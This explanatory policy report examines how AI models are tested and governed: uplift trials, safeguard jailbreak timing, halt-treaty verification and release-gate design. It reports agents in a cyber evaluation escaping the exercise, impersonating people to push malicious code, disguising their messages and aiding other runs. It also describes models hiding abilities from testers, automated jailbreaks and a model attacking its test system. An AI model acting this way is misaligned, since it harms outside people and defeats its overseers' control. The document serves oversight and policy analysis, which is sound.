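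Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were switched off. Over eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

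The main measure was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, against five in the internet group (6.6%), so two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The result is too uncertain to show that AI does not help. The interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

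The trial was less informative than planned because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and roughly 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an effect that a government would want to know about.

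The other measures suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The difference met that standard when the researchers counted only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. But this excludes 25 participants, and the people who remained in each group may have differed in ways that random assignment no longer balances. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers designed a further analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Together, these results suggest that the models probably helped beginners a little, and that a very large effect on the typical task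 is unlikely.

The participants' records suggest some reasons why the help was limited. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because physical techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. UK AISI, however, reports that heavier users did better in its own laboratory studies, but its Trends Report gives no figures for this finding. Hong and colleagues' result is better documented, although in both cases heavier users may have differed from lighter users in other ways.

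The models in the trial are also old. The trial added the newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, partway through, in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. UK AISI could rerun "The Last Ones" within weeks of getting a new version of Mythos Preview, but no institute can put 150 people in a laboratory for eight weeks every time a developer updates a model. Testers therefore have to use written tests for most new models and run an occasional laboratory trial to find out how far those tests overstate the danger. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, since better tools or more practised users could get more out of the same models. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

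### Measuring safeguards by the hour

UK AISI judges a model's safeguards by how long its staff take to find a universal jailbreak. The Trends Report's figure of a 40-fold increase in that time comes from comparing two systems released six months apart, both tested with requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the first system in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. Getting past the second took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

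The difference is large, but it comes from one test of each system, and the time depends on who was searching and how lucky they were. The test also measures only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or a beginner could have used them. UK AISI found less progress outside biology, and some recent systems still complied when testers used simple methods that anyone could find. A developer that advertises that its system resisted for seven hours should say which requests the testers tried.

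The 3/n rule is not much use here because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Attackers learn from each failure and can share a working method with others. If testers search for 40 hours and find no jailbreak, they can report that, but they cannot use it to put an upper limit on the share of attackers who would succeed.

Later work has made hours of expert time a less stable measure. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool does not need to repeat the expert's search by hand, so a safeguard test goes out of date when a better attack method appears, even if the developer has changed nothing.

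If a developer publishes a model's weights, testers also have to consider attackers who retrain the model. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on open models that work with proteins, whose developers can remove dangerous material from the training data. This filtering worked, but further training could undo its effect. Testers who only asked the model questions would have missed this weakness.

Testers cannot tell how strong a model's safeguards are from its general ability. In data from a public competition, UK AISI found that differences in ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Resistance seemed to depend mainly on how much work the developer had put into safeguards.

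### Why careful results can still mislead

A test stops being useful when models get nearly everything right. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in UK AISI's main cyber suite every time, even with the cap of 2.5 million tokens. The longest would take an expert 12 hours. The suite can show that the model handles tasks of that length, but it cannot distinguish a limit of 15 hours from one of 50. Harder tasks take time to build, and expert baselines for them are expensive because each one means paying an expert for days of work.

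Scores also rise when tasks leak. If a task and its solution appear online, a later model may have seen them in training or may find them during the test. Part of its score then comes from having seen the answer. UK AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret, mainly to prevent misuse. This also protects the tests from leaks, but it makes them harder for outside researchers to check.

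Other errors come from reading too much into a task. "The Last Ones" has no security staff defending it, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. It was equally careful about the model's failure on "Cooling Tower" in April. That range focuses on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so test results are an imperfect guide to how they will behave elsewhere.

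A good statement of a result includes the conditions that produced it. In UK AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, given 2.5 million tokens per task, the institute's own set-up, and tasks similar to those in its test suite. A minister would probably prefer a shorter sentence, but if an adviser drops the token limit, the minister may think that 16 minutes is the most the model can manage. If the adviser drops the reference to similar tasks, the minister may expect the same performance on a real hospital's network. The test supports neither conclusion. Comparisons with other countries' models need the same care, because a difference in set-up can look like a difference in ability.

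### When the test itself causes harm

Strong elicitation requires testers to give a model tools, time and freedom, and to remove its safeguards. This can be dangerous, as UK AISI found in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges. They had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access to download tools. In 10 runs, agents went outside the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

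In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm. The institute acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being alert and that no technical barrier would have stopped the agent.

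The behaviour began on 25 July, but UK AISI did not notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

The institute already had a warning from a case it had published a week earlier, in which a model given an accidentally unsolvable task ran code on an outside service to try to break into the testing system. Some of the July runs had a similar fault, with instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The fault does not fully explain what happened, because agents also broke out of the exercise in some runs where they had everything they needed. UK AISI accepts that it had judged open internet access a reasonable risk for earlier models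 and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

The incident also undermines the usual confidence intervals for such a test, which assume that one run does not affect another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. If agents can pass on help, 10 successes may consist of one independent success and nine that copied it.

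UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Eastern Eye reports that it also suspended testing of Mythos and informed the National Cyber Security Centre and the data protection regulator. The institute said staff would have to justify internet access for each test, and controls would limit which parts of the network an agent could reach. New monitoring would track runs as they happened and could block an agent's actions. Staff would also check beforehand that an agent could solve each task by the intended route, and would design tests assuming that the agent might try to go beyond them.

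By 28 September UK AISI was publishing new results on dangerous behaviour, this time from simulations. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models. On 1 October UK AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

These precautions can make the test results less accurate. A real attacker can use the whole internet, so a model confined to a few approved sites may fail at something it could do with full access. Testers can copy useful tools and websites into the simulation, but they have to guess in advance what the model will need, and if they guess wrong, they will underestimate its ability. An institute that gives the model more freedom may get a more accurate result, but it must monitor the model closely enough to stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers. Developers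 who lend a government versions of their models without safeguards have good reason to ask whether it can do that.

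## Verifying an international halt

A government that agrees to stop building more capable AI will want proof that its rivals have stopped too. Under most halt plans, that proof would come mainly from computer chips, which inspectors can count, and less from testing models. Testing still matters because a limit on computing power gradually allows more capable models than intended. Testing finished models is the most direct way to measure how much more capable they have become.

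### What the plans ask of testers

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Article IV bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations), a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer must hand over its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission.

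Under Article XIII of the draft, a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, "may require evaluations and other tests" of models from declared training. The results help the office judge whether to revise the limits on computing and research. Under Article IV, the office can also pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not specify which tests to use or what score would count as failing.

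Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computing power because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training a model, while nobody can reliably predict its abilities. If testers discover a dangerous ability after training, the model already exists, and inspectors have to control its use as well as the training of new models. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers, relies on testing despite that problem. A developer whose model fails a set of evaluations pauses some of its work, and other developers pause related work until safety precautions are in place. A failed test would therefore start the halt, whereas in MIRI's draft the halt is already in force and a test can only lead to changes in it.

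Other halt plans also start from hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a moratorium based on a limit on computing power. *Keep the Future Human* proposes building controls into chips, so that each chip could connect only to others on an approved list and would stop working when its licence ran out.

PauseAI, a campaign group, would give testers a larger role. It wants an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would act as a release gate, approving every deployment through a process that includes "red-teaming / model evaluations". (Red-teamers attack a system to find its weaknesses.) It would also approve new training runs above a certain size.

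*A Narrow Path*, a plan by ControlAI's staff, relies on national regulators to license developers and to allow deployment only with a valid safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Better tests would come later, once a stable international system is in place and scientists can build "a robust science and metrology of intelligence" (metrology is the study of measurement).

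ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes making UK AISI Britain's regulator. Developers would need a licence for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which MIRI would ban them, so a run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would break MIRI's treaty without needing a training licence. ControlAI would partly close this gap by prohibiting some abilities in models of any size, including escaping a designated environment and developing other AI systems. A board at the regulator could order a shutdown. ControlAI has made a similar request in the United States, where it suggests that developers' fees could fund the institute.

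ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the ban in Alex Sobel's bill as a first step towards an international agreement. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that bills of this kind usually have little chance of becoming law without government backing. But by July 2026 more than 125 UK lawmakers had backed ControlAI's call to recognise superintelligence as a security threat, according to Fortune (2026). City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that Jonathan Berry, a former AI minister, wants binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, which developers would have to test and equip with off switches.

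### Keeping a declared model below a line

ControlAI's list of prohibited abilities requires testers to show that a model cannot do something, which takes far more test runs than showing that it can. Under a treaty, two rival governments would also have to reach the same answer, but their test results could differ by chance alone.

Suppose a treaty bans any model that can escape from a secure test network, and one declared model escapes in 1% of attempts. American and Chinese testers each run it 100 times. Each team has a 37% chance of seeing no escapes, so there is a 46% chance that one team sees at least one escape and the other sees none. One government would report a violation and the other would report none, although neither had cheated. With 300 runs each, the chance of such a split falls to about 9%. Negotiators could reduce the problem further by fixing the number of runs in advance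 and agreeing that a single confirmed escape, seen by either team, counts as a breach.

Testers also need to agree on what counts as an escape and how thoroughly to test for one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which criticises a proposed American framework, finds no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI that improves itself, cyber-attacks or weapons of mass destruction. If American and Chinese testers used different tools and token budgets, they could get very different scores from the same model, and each side could accuse the other of choosing the set-up that suited it.

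Superintelligence is even harder to test for. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity, and no tester can safely check for that. Their draft treaty therefore presumes that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors have to prove only that the training run was too large.

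### How a compute cap becomes too loose

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a 2024 study of language models, led by Anson Ho, that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years a cap of 10²⁴ operations allows a model that would originally have needed 10²⁴ × gᵗ.

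With g = 3, developers can reach after two years what once took nine times the cap. If g were twice as high, at 6, they could reach what once took 36 times the cap. The table shows both rates and how low the cap would have to go to keep models at their original level. The higher rate is an assumption, included to show how much the results depend on the estimate of g.

| Years after the cap takes effect | What the cap is worth at 3x a year | Cap needed to hold ability steady at 3x | What the cap is worth at 6x a year | Cap needed to hold ability steady at 6x |
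|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

At the faster rate, the cap would have to fall within three years below 10²² operations, the level below which developers do not have to report training. At 3x a year, this would take a little over four years. A developer could then train a model as capable as the original cap allowed in about a week, using 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Clusters of that size would not be monitored under the draft treaty.

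The 3x figure is an average of past progress, and a single discovery can bring much larger gains. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such advance could undermine the cap with little warning. But their treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, so progress should slow if the ban works. Past figures are a poor guide to how fast the cap would lose its effect during a halt, so the treaty's testers would have to measure the rate.

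They could do this by keeping a fixed set of tasks and a fixed token budget. Suppose that when the treaty takes effect, they record the score of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations. Eighteen months later, a declared model trained with 2 × 10²³ operations gets the same score. Efficiency has improved fivefold, or about 2.9x a year. To restore the original limit, the coalition would have to lower the cap to 2 × 10²³ operations.

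Real scores would be less exact. Suppose the testers can determine only that the matching model used between 1.25 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ operations. The yearly gain could then be anywhere from 1.8x to 4x. Over the following two years, an unchanged cap would loosen by a further factor of about 3.4 at the low end and 16 at the high end. Testing on more tasks would narrow the range, but a government that wanted to keep the cap unchanged could still argue for the lower estimate of the yearly gain.

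Under the draft, the head of the Coalition Technical Body can change the cap immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and either can refuse, so testers could produce strong evidence for a lower cap and still not get one.

The same measurements might expose cheating. Above 10²² operations, developers may use only training methods on an approved list, so a large unexplained gain would suggest that somebody had done banned research. It could also have an innocent cause, such as better training data.

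Testers would also need to re-examine old models. Scher and colleagues point out that new prompting methods could make an existing model much better at an important task. Larger token budgets can do the same, as UK AISI's cyber tests showed. Neither improvement requires training, so a cap on training would not prevent it.

### Models that nobody declares

Article XIII covers models from declared training, but a government that was cheating would presumably not declare the model involved. A perfect record on declared models therefore does not show whether a country has built others.

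Finding undeclared models mostly means finding chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips or their equivalent. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By their estimate, 16 of these chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about 12 days and 100 chips about four months. The 100 chips would cost around $3 million at 2025 prices. A small hidden cluster could therefore reach the cap and then exceed it, especially if its owners had months to spare.

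To make violations harder to hide, the draft would have governments trace chip sales, monitor electricity use, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. They could also request up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, which would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of its own sites. Scher and colleagues compensate by giving both countries independent verification programmes that build on their intelligence services. The draft also authorises sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

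Testers become more useful once a suspect model comes to light, for example when inspectors find a copy or a company starts selling access to it. Suppose efficiency has improved by 3x a year for the first two years of the treaty, so models trained at the cap perform like ones that originally needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the suspect model performs like one that originally needed 5 × 10²⁵, somebody has probably used more computing power or better methods than the treaty allows.

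The test could not prove that they had broken a rule, or show which one. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The suspected model might be one of these, renamed and given a modest amount of permitted further training, or it might have been trained on an older model's answers. A surprising score would be a good reason to demand training records, but not to bomb a data centre.

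### Proving which model the testers saw

Even at a declared site, the operator could show testers one model and run another, so a good test score needs supporting evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes verification as one party's ability to attest to another's actions, and includes evaluation results among the claims that need verifying.

Inspectors could start by computing a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They would then have to confirm that the data centre was running the same file. MIRI's draft includes a method that would help, in which the operator declares what its chips have been doing and inspectors rerun some of those jobs to check the results. If 1% of the entries in the operator's log were false, inspectors who reran 300 entries chosen at random would have about a 95%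 chance of catching at least one. Rerunning logged jobs would not reveal a job the operator had left out of the log, so the draft also provides for cameras, measurements of power use and inspectors who stay on site.

An operator could also train a model to do badly on tests. The treaty's testers would be better able to detect this than UK AISI or CAISI are today, because Article IV entitles them to intermediate versions of a model as well as the finished one. They could compare versions to look for a sudden loss of ability, or retrain the finished model to see whether a missing ability returned. Either method could fail against an operator that expects it.

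Rival governments also need reasons to trust the testers. *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with enough independence from politicians, but *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* doubts that such independence would hold in China, citing failed enforcement in technology, finance and energy. Washington would be unlikely to take a Chinese regulator's word that a model had passed its tests, and Beijing would be just as wary of CAISI, whose remit includes assessing adversaries' systems. MIRI's draft treaty avoids this problem by having the treaty's own staff run the tests, though both countries would need to trust those staff.

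More thorough checks also reveal more about each side to the other. Training code could reveal a company's most valuable methods, and a detailed record of a biology test could help someone build a weapon. Article XIII therefore denies governments access to models they did not train and provides for a summary of the test results. Article IV bars inspectors from removing storage devices or data from a training site.

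But Article X requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates that bears on compliance, without filtering it. Read literally, this would give both countries far more than a summary, and they are the two with the most to hide from each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and call for strict confidentiality. Negotiators would still have to decide which article prevails if an American model fails a test and China asks for the full record.

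### Why halt supporters still want testers

Halt supporters themselves object that tests cannot prove a superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems of control to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. Testers could not safely rehearse for those problems with weaker models. They also could not check the system's reasoning by reading its weights, which remain largely opaque even to its developers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* warns that a model that recognised a test could hide its dangerous abilities. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls UK AISI important but argues that it cannot defend the country against a superintelligent system.

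This is why no halt plan can rely on a passing test score alone to lift the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including a research field with years of success at solving control problems, agreement among experts that its methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Safeguard tests could provide evidence on misuse, and repeated experiments could build up the record of success, but governments would still have to judge when the experts agreed. PauseAI would leave even more to politics. According to an extract published by AI for Less Suffering, its treaty would let a large enough coalition of countries veto deploying a superhuman system even if it was safe.

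Conditions this loose could keep a halt in place indefinitely. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before the coalition relaxed its limits, so either could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues accept the drawbacks of a long halt because they do not know how long the research will take and think even five years might be too short. Someone who considers the danger remote would have little reason to accept them.

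For supporters of a halt, tests are more useful as warnings than as proof of safety. Someone who wants to keep AI well below the dangerous level can accept tests that rarely prove a model harmless, because they can tighten the limits after a bad result without having to loosen them after a good one. A developer waiting to release a product would find that rule much harder to accept.

Halt supporters also want governments to test models before any treaty exists. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement is missing, and list measures governments could take now. They want a team inside the US government to assess American and foreign models under a standard framework, and to plan responses before AI reaches particular milestones. They also want the United States to work with China on standards for evaluating whether models could help someone make biological weapons.

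CAISI already does part of this work, though the administration it serves does not intend to halt AI. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders would agree to stop if they understood the danger, so halt supporters can still hope that CAISI's findings will change minds. Andy Burnham's use of UK AISI's letter in Parliament suggests that testers can at least influence the debate.

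## Deciding whether a model may be released

A single government can create a release gate by passing a law, whereas a halt needs the agreement of rival governments. The idea of a gate is best known from scientists' roadmaps, but only some of them ask for one. Others leave out government policy altogether, even though many of the same people worked on both kinds.

### What the roadmaps ask for

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues make the fullest case for government licensing in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, May 2024). They argue that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt development and deployment "in response to worrying capabilities" until adequate protections are ready. Most models would never need a licence, because the rules would tighten automatically at set levels of ability and relax if progress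 slowed. Governments would still build their licensing capacity now, in case of a sudden breakthrough.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In their Venice statement of September 2024, the participants asked developers to make a high-confidence safety case before deploying any model above a set level of ability. An earlier statement, from Beijing, named red lines that no system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval.

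Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask what governments should do if AI systems take over AI research and compress years of progress into months. Hinton and Bengio are among the authors, as are Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They suggest that policymakers consider requiring independent evaluation of a model before its developer uses it internally, setting conditions for continued development, and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. A government could combine these measures into an approval process, but the authors do not recommend one. Their caution probably made it easier for employees of affected companies to sign.

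The International AI Safety Report 2026, like the 2025 edition, only summarises evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a research agenda that excludes policy research. Its contributors, who took part as individuals, included staff of MIRI and ControlAI, which want a halt, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. They could all support research into risk thresholds without agreeing on what should happen to a model that crosses one.

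Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* "not a policy document". But they add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A release gate would be one such incentive, but a campaigner who cites the paper as a call for one overstates what it says.

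### How a gate would work

None of the roadmaps sets out a full procedure, but between them they cover most of the steps.

Legislators first have to decide which developers must apply. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues would focus on the few most powerful systems and spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. For their stricter audit rules, Chan and colleagues suggest covering either companies at the frontier of automated AI research or companies whose systems exceed a fixed level of ability. A frontier rule would miss a company that reached a dangerous ability a year after the leaders. A fixed level would cover that company, but it would also bring in more applicants every year as the ability became cheaper to develop. Officials need to know who must apply before anyone has tested the model, so they would probably use computing power as a first filter. The EU's AI Act presumes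 that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the level at which ControlAI would require a licence.

The authority must also choose the threshold at which it holds a model back. This threshold can apply to the model's abilities alone or to the danger that remains with safeguards in place. A model that could attack a company network but reliably refuses to would fail the first test and might pass the second. If the developer plans to publish the weights, only the first makes much sense, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want large safety margins because tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability. An authority worried about attacks like "The Last Ones" might therefore hold back a model that completes only 20 of the 32 steps.

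The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 100 times out of 100. Its true success rate could still be about 3%. If the government must prove danger, the developer can release the model. If the developer must prove safety, it has to run more tests or add protections. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues put the burden on developers, partly because tests miss things and governments may not be able to build the necessary expertise quickly.

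A developer would meet that burden with a safety case, the written argument that Venice's participants also wanted. Companies already write safety cases for aircraft and medical devices. The argument has to include claims that can be proven false. For example, a developer might claim that an expert would need at least 40 hours to get past its model's safeguards, and that its monitoring would detect an attack within a day. A tester who found a jailbreak in 10 hours would refute the first claim. The approach also suits people who disagree about how powerful AI will become. A developer can more easily show that a system is safe when its abilities are limited, so someone who expects progress to stall should expect the gate to hinder developers little.

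The government's testers would then look for flaws in the argument. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want outside auditors to be able to inspect a model's inner workings and retrain it, from the start of its development. The authority could leave most routine measurement to the developer and concentrate on the weakest claims, which would make the work manageable for a small staff. But this division of labour lets the developer choose the terms of the argument. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that companies make contestable decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and are not required to disclose them as decisions. It proposes a public classification of such choices. An authority could go further and publish, before anyone applies, what evidence it will accept.

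A gate also needs a time limit. The closest American precedent is the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409, which is voluntary and does not require a license. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a review may be too short to identify the risks. Thirty days would be enough to run a model through a cyber range, but not to repeat the eight-week laboratory trial with novices. Legislators would also have to decide what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Automatic approval would put pressure on an understaffed authority to finish, but could release a model that nobody had properly examined. Automatic refusal would let the authority block a model by doing nothing. A compromise would be to pause the time limit while the authority waits for the developer to answer a question.

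An authority could approve a model with restrictions. It could limit access to customers whose identity the developer has checked, or let the developer offer the model as a hosted service but not publish the weights.

The roadmaps give little guidance on appeals. A developer will want to go to court if the authority refuses its model, but customers and neighbours are unlikely to challenge an approval. Officials who dislike losing in court would then have a reason to approve doubtful models, unless the law also let outsiders appeal approvals. A refusal based on a classified weapons test would also be hard to appeal, because the judge would need clearance to read the evidence and the developer might have to argue its case without seeing it.

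Finally, the authority has to keep reviewing models after release, because a new scaffold or jailbreak can make an approved model dangerous. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues would make developers report incidents and hold them liable if their safety claims turn out false. Even a government that doesn't require approval before release may intervene afterward. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. If the threshold were written down, developers would at least know in advance what could lead to such an order.

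### Whether to act before release

Requiring approval before release does little about harm that begins inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running internally at OpenAI. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use their new systems first on their own research, so much of that research could become automated without outsiders noticing. A strict approval requirement might make this worse, because a developer that could not sell a model could still use it to build the next one, and the public would know less about what the company had.

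An authority cannot test a model before training, because the model does not exist yet. It could examine only the developer's plans, including how the company will protect the weights from theft and what results would make it stop. The authority could test a model before the developer uses it internally, but developers produce many intermediate versions, and a 30-day wait for each would nearly halt their research.

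The waits would matter even more if research accelerated. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, if current estimates hold and no other bottleneck appears. As much progress would then happen during a 30-day review as happens in 10 months today. They suggest that governments might instead put auditors or supervisors inside certain companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

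The most workable arrangement is probably to check security before training, and to test a model before the developer uses it widely in-house or gives it new powers, such as unsupervised internet access. People on site could monitor the versions in between, and the full safety case could wait until release. Developers would dislike the test most, because it would slow work that competitors elsewhere might continue.

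### How often a gate would be wrong

Testing can lead an authority to release dangerous models and hold back harmless ones. Suppose an authority tests 100 models, five of which are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. On average, the authority would hold back four dangerous models and release one. It would also hold back 9.5 of the 95 harmless models. Only four of the 13.5 models held back, or about 30%, would be dangerous.

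Most refusals are mistakes, and a developer could fairly complain about that. But a refused model is about six times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random, and only about 1% of approved models are dangerous, so the authority could fairly defend its decisions.

The authority can change the balance by moving the threshold. The table is based on three assumptions: dangerous models tend to score higher on the test than safe ones, the two groups' scores overlap, and each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width.

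| Score at which the authority holds a model back | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models released | Harmless models held back | Share of held-back models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.75 | 0.25 | 28.5 | 14% |
| Middle (the example above) | 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 30% |
| High | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 51% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one stops another 0.75 dangerous models and holds back another 19 harmless ones, or about 25 harmless models for each extra dangerous one. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about access, that holding back a model costs $250 million in lost sales. The low threshold would then be worthwhile if a dangerous release did more than about $6.3 billion of harm on average. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might well do that much harm, while one that made fraud slightly easier might not, so an authority could reasonably set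 different thresholds for different harms. The cost to society would be lower than $250 million if customers bought another company's model in the meantime.

The results depend heavily on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, about 7% of the models held back at the middle threshold would be dangerous. If 20 in 100 were, the share would be 67%, but four dangerous models would get through. A gate is therefore likely to look most excessive in its early years, when dangerous models are rare, and it will miss more of them later, as they become more common, unless the test improves.

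Retesting the held-back models would reduce false alarms. If the second test had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, 77% of the models that failed both would be dangerous. But the number of dangerous models released would rise from 1 to 1.8. The errors might well be related, since a model that recognised one test and hid its abilities could do the same in the next. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge to safety testing. A test might therefore do worst on the most dangerous models.

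A real authority would not know its error rates with any precision. A dangerous model might cause no visible harm for months after approval, and if the authority refused a harmless model, there would be no public use to show that the refusal was a mistake. As a partial remedy, testers could take a model with a known dangerous ability, train it to hide that ability, and see how often their colleagues find it.

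### The European Commission's powers

China requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, which mainly checks content. The European Union has the closest thing to the scientists' gate. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and ask for corrective measures under Article 93. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks including weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

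If the Commission has a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, adds that a company that refuses access or ignores an order faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, 3% is about 11 days' sales, so a fine could cost less than a five-week delay. An order to withdraw the model would be more serious than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

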